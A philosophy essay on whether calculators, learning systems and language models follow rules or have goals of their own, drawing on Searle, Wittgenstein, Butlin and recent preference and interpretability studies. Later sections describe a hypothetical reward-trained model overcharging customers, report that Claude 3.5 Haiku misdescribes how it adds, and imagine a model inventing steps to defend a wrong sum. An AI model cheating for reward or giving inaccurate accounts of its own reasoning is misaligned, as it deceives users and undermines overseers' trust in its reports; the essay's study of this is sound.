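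In *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), John Searle reached a conclusion similar to Shanker's, but he relied on meaning. When he follows the rule "Drive on the left-hand side of the road" in Britain, he says, the rule's meaning helps cause what he does. A computer's program, he says, determines its states by their form alone, so meaning plays no part. He accepts describing this as rule-following only as a metaphor, because the computer literally only acts in accord with formal procedures.

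In Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in Chinese characters, and he looks up their shapes in the book and passes out other characters that make excellent replies. Searle concludes that the man does not understand Chinese, although he does everything a computer running the program would do. The man is still following rules, since he understands English and checks the shapes against the book. He is in the same position as the man who adds 1 without knowing that the marks are numbers. If Searle is right about computers, a computer understands neither Chinese nor the rule book.

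Durt, in *From Calculus to Language Game*, objects that Searle takes for granted that such a book is possible. He also argues that creative rule-following, as in open-ended conversation, takes a kind of understanding that rigid rule-following does not. He agrees with Searle, however, that the states of the circuits do not determine what they represent, and he thinks users often credit the machine with an interpretation they supplied themselves.

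### What a device is for

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini denies that computing has to involve meanings. On the mechanistic account he sets out in *Physical Computation* (2015), a computer is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs according to a rule that depends only on differences between the inputs, such as high and low voltage. He uses "rule" to mean just a mapping from inputs and internal states to outputs, which nothing has to represent or consult.

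What the device computes then depends on its function and on how its parts contribute to that function. A calculator that shows 115 for 68 + 57 has miscomputed, because showing such answers is not what it is for. On this account, the reinterpreted gate is less of a problem than it looked. If "AND" and "OR" are only names for two ways of labelling the same relation between voltages, the device computes that relation and the names don't matter. If the names are supposed to mean more than that, we have to look at what the rest of the machine does with the gate's output. In an ordinary calculator, pressing the key marked "1" might make a wire high, which might in turn make the display show a "1". The inverted reading would conflict with the way the gate is connected to that key and display, even though it fits the gate on its own.

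Someone could still reinterpret the marks on the keys. *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?* (2022) describes a device with a few buttons that we *call* "1", "2" and "3", and a screen that shows similar-looking figures. Pressing "1", "+", "2" and "=" makes it display "3". If a community gave these shapes different meanings, the device might not be adding for them. Piccinini can reply that a device's function depends on what it regularly does for the creatures that use it, and that shopkeepers use this one to add. This seems right, but it makes the standard for what the device should do depend on the shopkeepers' goals. Hacker, who traces machines' purposes to people, could accept Piccinini's whole reply.

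Piccinini's account therefore explains how a calculator can be wrong without requiring that it follow a rule. A critic of the argument about machines would need to point to something more than error, and the stored program is the best candidate.

### Instructions in memory

The half-adder's circuit is arranged so that its outputs fit the rule for addition, but the rule isn't written anywhere in it. A modern computer, by contrast, keeps its program in memory as patterns of 1s and 0s. A counter holds the address of the next instruction. The machine copies the pattern at that address into a part called the decoder, and the pattern makes the decoder open a path to a circuit, such as the adder or the one that compares two numbers. The counter then moves on to the next address. If someone changes the pattern for "add" to the one for "subtract", the machine subtracts from then on, with no change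 to its wiring.

A commenter on Piccinini's blog post *Do Universal Turing Machines Execute Programs?* compares this with the difference between conforming to rules and being governed by them. A Turing machine's configuration determines what it does, so it only conforms to rules, whereas a program governs a stored-program computer. The comparison has some force. Quine said that a rule guides behaviour if it causes that behaviour, and the stored instruction is a cause of what the computer does. The instruction is also in the machine, unlike the reasons for choosing the half-adder's circuits, which were in the engineers' minds.

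So executing a stored instruction may well be a thinner sort of rule-following. It satisfies the guidance premise, and it explains why programmers say that computers follow instructions, when nobody says this of a planet. It also shows one way to avoid a regress like Lewis Carroll's, since the computer doesn't need a further instruction telling it how to obey the pattern for "add". The decoder's wiring determines how it responds. But the reason premise requires more. The pattern for "add" opens a path to the adder as a key opens a lock, but that doesn't make it a consideration in favour of adding.

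The weaker version of the premise, that a rule-follower regards some steps as wrong and corrects them for that reason, is a more interesting test. Some computers do correct themselves. On a spacecraft, where radiation can change a stored 1 to a 0, three processors may do the same sum. Another circuit compares their answers, passes on the one that at least two agree on, and resets any processor that disagrees. This looks rather like what the girl did when she told her brother that "39" was wrong.

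But if two of the processors have the same fault and both give 115 for 68 + 57, the circuit will reject the correct answer, 125. It responds only to disagreement, which its designers use as a sign of error, so it can't distinguish a processor that is outvoted from one that is wrong. The girl can also be mistaken, but if both her brothers got the sum wrong, she could stick to her answer and count again. Engineers could add more checks to the circuit, such as subtracting 57 from the answer to see whether 68 is left. With enough checks, it may become hard to say what the system lacks, except that it never regards any of the results as mattering.

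### Neurons and people

The most obvious objection to arguing from the circuits is that neurons likewise explain every step a person takes. When Jones writes 125, nerve cells fire and muscles move her hand, and a complete physiology might predict all of it without mentioning addition. Wittgenstein says that the human body comes as close as possible to being a machine. If voltages fully explain a calculator's output without the rule, neurons seem to explain Jones's answer without it too.

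Malcolm would have accepted the last step. In "The Conceivability of Mechanism" (1968), he asked what would follow if a theory of the nervous system could explain every movement of the human body that outside forces do not cause. *Malcolm's Argument* reconstructs his answer. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof, and he climbs a ladder to get it. There are two ways to explain why he climbs:

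- He wants his hat and believes that he has to climb the ladder to get it. Anyone who has a goal and believes that something is necessary for it will do that thing, unless something prevents or outweighs it.
- His nervous system is in a certain state. Whenever a nervous system of that kind is in that state, the body makes those movements.

Malcolm held that the principle in the first explanation is true a priori, because it is part of what it is to have a goal. The law in the second is contingent, since nature might have worked differently. A principle that must hold cannot depend on one that might not have held, so the neural law cannot underlie the explanation by goals. Suppose that going without food makes people hungry only because it starves their cells. The law about food then depends on the law about cells. Malcolm thought that goals and neurons could not be related in this way.

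But if the neural theory were complete, the man would climb the ladder whenever he was in the right neural state, whatever he wanted. Malcolm concluded that the man's desire for the hat would then explain nothing. *Malcolm's Argument* extends this to machines, arguing that no machine acts on goals or is autonomous because engineers can give a complete causal explanation of everything a machine does.

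If Malcolm is right, the objection about neurons fails because, although people would not follow rules if neurons explained all their movements, nobody should grant that neurons do. He added that nobody could coherently assert that they do, because asserting something is itself an intentional act. This way of distinguishing Jones from her calculator has a serious drawback, because it makes everyone's ability to follow rules depend on there being movements that physiology can't explain. The argument about assertion also doesn't show that there are such movements, since a theory could be true even if nobody could coherently assert it.

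His critics think the argument fails at an earlier step. Even if the principle about goals is a priori, it doesn't settle whether this man has the goal, or whether anything is preventing him from acting on it. We know a priori that bachelors are unmarried, but whether Tom is a bachelor depends on contingent facts about him. In the same way, whether the man wants his hat may depend on his neurons. Alvin Goldman replied to Malcolm in 1969 that a law of nature might link a want to a neural state. Both explanations could then be true, and the man would not have climbed without the want. Jaegwon Kim later argued that one event cannot have two complete and independent explanations. On that principle, Malcolm's two explanations are compatible if one depends on the other, or if wanting the hat is being in a certain neural state, as Davidson thought.

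These replies also remove one argument against machines following rules. If a complete neural explanation doesn't rule out Jones following a rule, then a complete electrical explanation doesn't by itself rule out a calculator following one.

Another answer to the objection is that it confuses a person with a part of her. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Maxwell Bennett and Peter Hacker argue that it makes no sense to say that a brain decides, believes or follows rules. People do these things, though they could not do them without brains. Jones's neurons no more add than her hand does. What her neurons do therefore does not compete with what she does, and one finds out whether she follows the rule by watching her calculate, explain herself and correct her mistakes. *do computers compute? do calculators calculate?* also questions the claim that the brain calculates, because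 people do not use the brain, as they use a computer, as a device in a practice that gives its states meaning.

Dennett objected that scientists can usefully describe parts of the brain as doing something *like* believing or deciding, in a reduced sense, and that Bennett and Hacker had only reported how people ordinarily talk. But Bennett and Hacker's charge also works against those who bring it in arguments about machines, since nobody should expect a transistor, any more than a neuron, to follow the rule for addition. Some of Searle's critics gave a version of this reply to the Chinese Room. They said that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still would not understand Chinese. The critics' point at least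 shows that we have to ask what the whole machine does, and in what setting, because examining the half-adder cannot settle the matter.

### Two minutes of England

In part VI, §34 of the *Remarks*, Wittgenstein stresses the setting of an action. He imagines that a god creates a country in the middle of a wilderness, and that it exists for only two minutes. The country is an exact copy of part of England and of everything that happens there in that time. Children are in school, and one man is doing just what a mathematician in England does when he calculates. Wittgenstein asks whether we should say that this man is calculating, and suggests that we could imagine a past and a future for these two minutes that would make us call what he is doing something quite different.

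A man might write "68 + 57 = 125" as part of a ceremony in which people copy such figures to bring rain. While he writes, his neurons, movements and even feelings could be the same as if he were adding the numbers. So an exact description of what happens inside him would not be enough to show that he is calculating, and the same must be true of an exact description of the voltages in a machine.

In *Robots and Rule-following*, Diane Proudfoot uses this part of Wittgenstein's thought to distinguish him from Turing. Both looked for intelligence outside the head, but Turing considered only behaviour, whereas Wittgenstein also considered history and surroundings. She concludes that most, and perhaps all, future robots will not reason or use language, however well they perform. She takes this to be an argument against the hope of building an artificial thinker, but not against building robots.

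The two-minute man is a person, so the example counts against him as much as against any machine. Some philosophers therefore think it proves too much. If the country lasted another hour, the man might notice that he had forgotten to carry a digit and explain to a colleague why this mattered. He would still have only that short past, but it would be odd to insist that he was not following a rule. Wittgenstein mentions the future as well as the past, and perhaps enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

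The history of a conventional calculator includes people who learned arithmetic, but nobody ever taught or corrected the calculator itself. By contrast, Proudfoot (2017) describes Turing's proposed "child machine", which begins largely unorganised and which teachers then organise by training, as Turing thought they did with an infant's cortex.

Suppose a shop takes on a robot of this kind. Over several months the staff teach it to write bills, scold it when it overcharges, and send it back to apologise to customers. Eventually it begins to question the prices on worn labels and to correct the other staff. It uses numerals outside mathematics, and it learned them through that use. Those who deny that it follows a rule can no longer argue that it lacks a history of teaching or a place in a practice.

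The maker might then copy the robot's memory into ten thousand others. When the copies leave the factory, they resemble the two-minute man in that nobody has taught them anything. But each copy adds as it does because someone taught the first robot to, whereas a god made the two-minute man on a whim. It would be strange if the first robot followed the rule and its copies merely conformed to it until a customer corrected them.

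## Whether a machine could have goals and interests of its own

A defender of the machine premise can say that nothing about the bills matters to the robot that learned to write them, and that any goal it seems to have belongs to its builders. She needs a reason that applies to every machine executing a program, not just to pocket calculators.

### Life and need

Hans Jonas gave one such reason in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), where he distinguished having a purpose from serving one. Norbert Wiener and two colleagues had called a torpedo purposeful in 1943 if it used feedback to steer towards its target. Jonas objected that such a device only serves the purpose of the people who use it. The torpedo gains nothing from hitting the ship, whereas a hungry fox that catches a rabbit gets food it needs.

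Jonas traced this difference to metabolism. A machine consists of the same parts whether it is running or switched off, but an organism keeps replacing the matter it consists of and falls apart if it stops taking in more. He thought an organism's existence could matter to it because its existence depends on what it does.

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves, developed the idea. Evan Thompson's example in *Mind in Life* (2007) is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The sugar has the same chemical structure whether or not there are any bacteria, but it is food only for something that can live on it. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that a system must not only keep rebuilding itself but also register that it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and change what it does in time. Otherwise it would be either alive or dead,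 and nothing in between would be better or worse for it. Even bacteria reliably avoid harmful stimuli, and Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, accepts that in a minimal sense they pursue goals.

This explains well how things can be good or bad for an organism. But plants also maintain themselves, and they don't act for reasons. The account also doesn't show that only living things can have reasons. The retired clerk who adds up bus numbers isn't doing it to survive. Di Paolo and two colleagues suggested in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017) that habits maintain themselves too, since a habit lasts only while one keeps practising it. A person can then have a stake in her way of life as well as in staying alive. But if habits can create a stake, having a stake may not require a metabolism, and a machine might have such habits.

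### Machines with something to lose

If machines lack needs, engineers could try to give them some. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots that are easy to damage. Engineers usually give robots tough bodies and reliable power. Man and Damasio suggested soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could register a tear or a strain and would have to keep its own condition within the limits it needs to keep working, as living bodies do when they sweat or shiver. They thought such a robot might have something equivalent to feelings.

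*Need Is All You Need* (2022), which they wrote with Hartmut Neven, tested part of the idea in software. They built a neural network that classified pictures of handwritten digits. Recognising a digit could raise or lower the network's own rate of learning, so it had to classify accurately to keep itself working well. When they kept changing which label went with which picture, this network adapted better than ordinary ones, especially when the labels changed quickly.

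A computer game character whose "hunger" is only a number on the screen has no real need, just as a simulated storm is not wet. This argument is less convincing for the network, because a lower learning rate does make it learn more slowly. A better argument against the network having needs is that it cannot permanently lose anything, since the researchers can always restart it from a saved copy. Jonas would add that the network exists whether or not it is running.

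But some organisms can stop and start too. A tardigrade, a tiny animal, can dry out until its metabolism almost stops, then revive years later when it gets wet. Water still matters to it. An engineered need could therefore be a real one, if the machine's continued working depends on what it does and it can act to protect itself. The network is a very minimal example, because it has little more than one number to maintain. And even a robot that clearly has a need might only be like the rat that avoids soap, which has a stake in what it eats but shows no sign of treating anything as incorrect.

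### Designed and evolved purposes

Engineers would also have chosen the soft robot's needs. Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes the intuition that a robot's design ties it to its designer's intentions, so that a Mars rover's actions are only an extension of its engineers' actions.

Daniel Dennett replies that people did not choose their basic purposes either, because natural selection gave them those purposes. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he imagines someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and sleeps in a capsule inside a robot that has to look after him. He can't foresee the dangers, so he builds the robot to find its own energy, deal with other robots and revise its plans, and it may end up with projects that have little to do with him. Dennett argues that anyone who says all the robot's goals are really the sleeper's should also say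 that people's goals are really their genes' goals, since human bodies evolved to preserve genes. If people's goals are their own despite this, the robot's may be too.

An obvious answer is that genes don't want anything. The robot could get its goal from the sleeper, who had one before he built it, but there was nobody for people to get theirs from. This answer breaks the parallel, but it makes having a goal of one's own depend on whether anyone else intended it. If parents chose an embryo's genes so that their daughter would love music, her love of music would still be her own. Some machines, such as Boden's simulated insects, have programs that nobody designed in detail, and Berkich points out that engineers need not know how an evolved program works. It would be strange if two identical robots differed in whether they had goals of their own because one's program evolved and an engineer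 wrote the other's by hand.

A second answer, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is that behaviour is action only if the creature has learned to produce it in response to what it detects. For example, a bird finds that red pellets taste good and learns to peck when it sees them. Dennett asked why this connection had to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a simple reply, which is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents. The scarlet gilia, for example, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so it must have some internal state that tracks the season. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, and adds that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into making it.

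But learning does not distinguish people from machines. Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing could be both artificial and a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn. Berkich compares the older picture of programming to a toy car whose route is set by notches cut into a plastic disc. A robot with sensors that learns by trial and error is more like a car that cuts new notches when it runs into things. The robot's makers decided how it would learn, but not everything it would learn to do.

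### A robot that shoots at blue things

A machine can also seem to have a goal without having one. In the blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), Scott Alexander imagines a robot with a camera and a laser. It moves forward, scans its surroundings and fires at anything that registers as blue enough. People watching it would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

If someone puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, it fires at the hologram every time and never at the projector. If someone fits it with a lens that inverts colours, it starts to shoot at yellow things. Alexander concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that the goal belonged to the people who built it.

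Something with a goal can still be fooled, as when a person trying to stay awake drinks decaffeinated coffee by mistake. But the robot keeps firing at the hologram even after Alexander gives it a separate module with human-level intelligence and teaches it how holograms work, because its program does not use this knowledge. The person would switch to regular coffee once she learned that hers had no caffeine.

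In the comments, Wei Dai proposes a robot that does use predictions. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and chooses actions to reduce the number of blue cells. He asks what this robot really wants, given that the world is not such a grid. There may be no exact answer, but the same is true of many human wants, such as a child's wish to live on a cloud.

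### How a machine learns to pursue an outcome

Reinforcement learning makes a machine's behaviour depend on its effects. After each action, the system receives a numerical *reward*. From these rewards it builds *value estimates*, predictions of the total reward it will collect if it takes a given action in a given situation. Its *policy* is its way of choosing actions, for example by taking the one with the highest estimate. Butlin describes a system that learned in this way to play Atari video games as well as people do, using only the pixels on the screen and the score.

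After each step, the system works out how far its estimate was off:

- error = reward + (discount × best estimate for the next situation) − old estimate.

The discount makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a system playing a game can pick up either a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a chest worth 10. All its estimates start at 0, the discount is 0.9, and it corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it opens the chest, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the chest rises to 5. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for taking the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin never goes above 1, so from then on the system takes the key, even though picking it up earns no points.

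For Butlin, having a goal means acting as this system does when it takes the key because of what taking it leads to. He contrasts the system with AlexNet, which has a function, as a heart does, but no goal. Researchers trained AlexNet to sort pictures into a thousand categories by showing it the right answer each time. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of another.

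Engineers could train a second network to copy the game player's moves by showing it the right move in each situation. Butlin accepts that, on his view, this network would have no goal even though it would play identically, because its own training was never sensitive to what the moves led to. Yet he counts the original player as an agent even after its engineers have switched off its learning. The two systems would then behave alike, neither could still learn, and they would differ only in their past. It is hard to accept that only one of them has a goal, for the same reason that it was hard to deny that the two-minute man, given another hour, could follow a rule.

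In a 2023 article, Butlin argued that some of these systems, called *model-based*, also act for reasons. They learn which situations each action leads to and how good those situations are, and use both to decide what to do. The game player above only attaches a number to taking the key. A model-based player represents the fact that the key opens the chest. Given the player's goal, this fact counts in favour of taking the key, so Butlin concluded that the player acts for a reason. Dung objects that this shows only that the system controls its behaviour by calculating outcomes. He thinks the considerations must also be reasons *for* the system, and that one way to meet this condition is to have beliefs and be able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

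Requiring reflection would rule out the girl who counts in twos, so it seems too demanding for the argument about rules. But Butlin's condition is too weak. Suppose the model-based player takes the clerk's job, and its reward is the shop's takings. If it learns that customers rarely check their bills, it will write 135 as the total of 68 and 57. The cheating clerk does the same, but he knows that 135 is the wrong total, while for the system it is only the number that brings in more money. The system pursues an outcome, and may even have a reason to write 135, but it need not hold its sums to any standard.

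### What language models prefer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in human-written text. Butlin denies that such a model has goals, because during this training its outputs don't affect its later inputs. Dung, who ascribes goals to a system whenever doing so helps predict or explain its behaviour, says it has the goal of predicting text accurately. Developers then usually train the model further. Butlin's example is InstructGPT, which they trained by reinforcement learning to give responses that people rate highly. Each word such a model writes becomes part of its next input, and the rating depends on the whole response. This training therefore looks like the kind that can produce a goal in Butlin's sense, though it is less clear what the goal would be.

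Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out what language models want by making them choose. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models two descriptions at a time, in both orders, and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. From the choices they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's value varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

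- P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The larger the language model, the better this formula fitted its choices. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce a cycle, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models' choices formed cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated value over 60 per cent of the time. Some of the implied values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that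 value systems have emerged in these models.

One objection is that the format forces models to express preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When the models were asked what they preferred, the share of such answers ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent. "It depends" can be a sensible answer to a hard moral question, but it does not reveal a ranking. Models' stated values may also differ from their choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared two models' direct rankings of 16 values with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. The correlation was negative for both models, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both ranked privacy fourteenth when asked directly, but first in their choices.

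*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the coherence Mazeika and colleagues found survived translation into seven languages and the addition of unrelated text, so it is not just an effect of wording. Earlier questionnaires, by contrast, gave different results when researchers changed the language or the order of the questions. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore varied the outcomes. Someone who would rather save a forest than a museum should normally still choose the forest if it contains more wildlife. They turned 100 outcomes into ladders of seven increasingly desirable steps and compared every step with the same 30 other outcomes. A coherent chooser should never pick a higher step over one of those outcomes less often than it picks a lower step. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences met this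 standard, and the best configuration reached 80.1 per cent. Larger models were not reliably more coherent, though letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering helped.

This is a strict test, because one reversal anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If every step were equally likely to go wrong, a pass rate of 59.5 per cent would mean about one step in twelve went wrong. The models' choices usually moved in the right direction, and people might not do much better. So the result is evidence against the models having a precise and stable ranking, but not against their having any preferences.

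Whether these preferences ever lead a model to act matters more for the machine premise. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models and could predict 94.4 per cent of further choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund something the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which cause each was written for. Entries written for the preferred cause won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Entries written after the models were told to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. The models could therefore have done better work, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not lead them to do it.

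This is good evidence that the measured rankings are not goals that models pursue in whatever they do, but it isn't evidence that the models have no goals. A conscientious translator works equally hard for a client she likes and one she doesn't, because she wants every translation to be good. In "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach the question through interpretationism, the view that a system's desires are those that make the best sense of its behaviour. On that view, a desire to do what the user asks might explain these results better than a desire to save one nation's citizens and not another's. But that desire cannot fully explain the results, because the models did worse work for causes that most people would consider harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with entries for which no cause was mentioned.

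### Saying "I shall"

Baker (1981) objects that machines cannot form intentions, as agents must, because they lack an irreducible first-person perspective. She adds that they cannot even try to avoid mistakes, since this means intending to conform to a rule. If she is right, machines don't follow rules in the full sense, even if they have preferences and interests.

Baker uses a story to explain why intentions need a first-person perspective. J. Johnson, a millionaire, loses his memory and ends up on a sheep farm in Vermont. He reads in the newspaper that J. Johnson is rich, and believes it, without believing that *he* is rich. No description of himself can replace "I" in his thoughts, because he might not realise that he fits it. Baker takes an intention to be a thought such as "I shall go home", so anyone who forms one must be able to think of herself as "I".

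Baker argues that machines lack this ability because nobody could program it. She thinks there are no rules for getting from facts about someone to thoughts about oneself, so there are none to put in a program. Oedipus, for example, knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads, and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not conclude that he was the killer. Baker also thinks a computer uses "I" merely as a name. One could build a computer that answered questions about "I" as if "I" named a different computer, whereas a person who thinks "I have heartburn" may be wrong about the heartburn but not about whose it is.

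Berkich replies that Baker's requirement for intentions is too strong even for people. A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree without first thinking "I shall climb this tree". On Davidson's account, which Berkich prefers, someone acts with an intention if she wants a certain result, believes that what she is doing will bring it about, and acts because of this in the right way. Her belief must be about herself, but she need not think of herself *as* herself. Baker later allowed something similar. A dog that wants its bone and digs where it buried it has what she called a rudimentary first-person perspective, without any concept of itself. Berkich suggests that the Mars rovers, which mapped the ground and chose their own routes, formed intentions of the crudest sort. But he admits that showing that a machine can have beliefs and desires would take further argument.

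A machine can at least reproduce the difference between Johnson's two beliefs. Suppose ten robots work in a warehouse, and a screen shows that robot 7 has a low battery. Robot 7 reads the screen but has lost the record of its own number, so it keeps working. When its internal sensor detects a low battery, it goes to the charger. The robot receives the same information about itself both times, but it acts only when the information comes through its own sensor, not when it comes as a fact about "robot 7". Baker could fairly say that this is not self-consciousness. But if a dog's perspective is enough for simple intentions, her argument no longer rules out machines that have them.

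### Which goals and interests current systems have

The questions that distinguished the plant from the conscript give different answers for different machines.

| | Can things be good or bad for it? | Does it care about what it is doing? | Does it have a goal of its own in doing it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot that shoots at blue things | No | No | No, only its builders' |
| The game player that learned to take the key | Probably not | No sign of it | Yes, if Butlin is right |
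| A soft robot that must protect itself | Yes, unless this takes metabolism | Disputed | Plausibly, to stay in working order |
| A language model trained as an assistant | Disputed | Disputed | Plausibly, to do what the user asks |

Nobody has yet built the full soft robot that Man and Damasio described. The case that systems now in use have goals is much stronger than the case that they have welfare. If "goal" means an outcome that a system has learned to bring about, some machines have goals. The machine premise is still plausible for language models if it is about needs like an organism's, because language models do not have to do anything to stay in existence.

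The modest reading, on which the follower regards getting a step right as worthwhile, matters most for following rules. A reward can lead a system to produce right answers without regarding getting them right as worthwhile, just as rewarding it for the shop's takings could lead it to produce wrong ones. A defender of the premise can point this out, but she cannot assume that no amount of training would lead a system to regard getting answers right as worthwhile. If a language model went back to a sum that its user had already accepted and corrected it because it was wrong, she would have to explain why getting the sum right was not a goal of the model's own.

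## Language models that are given rules in words

Suppose a shop owner tells a language model to round every total down to the nearest pound, and it writes £125 for a bill of £125.60. Nobody programmed it to round down. Its program turns the text into lists of numbers and repeatedly multiplies them by large matrices to calculate a probability for each possible next word. The same program would have run if the owner had asked it to round up or to answer in French.

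A pocket calculator's circuits embody the rule for addition, and this is the only rule anyone is tempted to say it follows. A language model could be said to follow the program it executes or the rule in the sentence it receives. It can execute the program perfectly and still break the owner's rule by writing £126. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a 2025 blog post, suggests that a model seems to follow a simple rule when, for certain inputs, its huge computation reduces to that rule. So the fact that a model executes matrix operations does not show whether it follows the owner's rule.

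The guidance premise requires the owner's rule to help explain the total. To test whether the sentence is a cause, one can change "down" to "up" and see whether the total changes. But a sentence can also cause what it forbids. "Never mention the colour of the drill" might make a model more likely to mention the colour, because the word "colour" is now in its input. For the rule to guide the model, what the model writes has to vary with what the sentence *requires*. The weaker reason premise adds that the model must treat the sentence as a standard, so that it would correct £126 because the total should have been rounded down.

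Rules also reach models through their training text, which is no longer available when they answer. Researchers then have no sentence to change, and the behaviour may only be pattern-governed, like the toddler's use of "red". They have looked for evidence of whether models follow rules in the models' internal processes and in what the models write about their own answers, often using addition as the test case.

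### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59". The researchers divided the network's activity into "features", patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and estimated how the features affect one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other determines that the answer ends in 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The model combines the two results to get 95.

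When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They found no sign of this method, only the same two paths as before. They propose that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process.

The path for the last digit does more than recall one memorized sum. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts times in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it works out the year of a journal article by adding the volume number, 36, to the year before the journal began, 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The model therefore has a fairly general way of adding, which it uses even where there is no plus sign, but this method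 differs from the one it described.

Other models add in other ways. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct does something more complex than matching patterns or retrieving stored answers, but does not accurately execute a human algorithm. According to *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024), the small model Gemma-2-2b has not learned general rules for adding two numbers. IAIFI, a research institute for artificial intelligence and physics, summarises work in which models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helix.

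A model that adds this way may still be following the rule for addition, because the rule determines only which answer is right. Someone who uses an abacus follows it too. But if a user tells Haiku to add the columns from the right and carry, and it uses the two paths instead, it has conformed to the rule for addition without following the instruction.

### People who misreport their methods

People are often wrong about their own methods as well. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost all denied that it had any effect. In 1998 Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German schoolchildren problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most started answering so quickly that they must have been skipping the last two numbers,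 but they still said they had added and subtracted them. It would be odd to conclude that these children weren't following the rules of arithmetic.

"How did you get that?" can be a question about a process or a request for a justification. Haiku's answer misdescribes the process but justifies the result well, since adding the columns does show that 95 is right. On Queloz's reading of Wittgenstein, people who give their reasons aren't reporting an inner process, so they can be wrong about the process without being wrong about the reason.

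This counts in the model's favor only if it would correct its answer when the method it cites gives a different one. Suppose researchers interfered with the path that computes the last digit so that Haiku wrote 98, and then asked it to check its answer. If it added the columns, got 95 and withdrew its first answer, it would be using the columns as the woman on the island used her pebbles. If it invented a carry to defend 98, its explanation would count for no more than a calculator displaying "because addition requires it".

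There is also reason to doubt that models' explanations draw on what produced their answers. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model produces its explanation after the answer, in a separate computation, and that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever led to the answer. Even when an explanation leaves out a cause, though, the model may have used information about that cause in producing the explanation.

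Some experiments seemed to show that models can detect their own internal states. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added activity patterns for particular concepts to Claude models, which sometimes reported interference. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried a version of this on four other models and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported interference in this condition also, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They may have detected something unusual without monitoring their own states.

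*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make models better at explaining their internal computations. If it can, their explanations will be more useful to engineers. But a person can have a reason for following a rule without knowing how their brain carries it out. A clerk adding up a bill has a reason for carrying the 1 even if he knows nothing about his neurons.

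### Whether written reasoning guides the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The blog post on arithmetic argues that this reasoning is only more output, and compares correcting it to Achilles arguing with the Tortoise. But each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so a written step can at least influence what follows.

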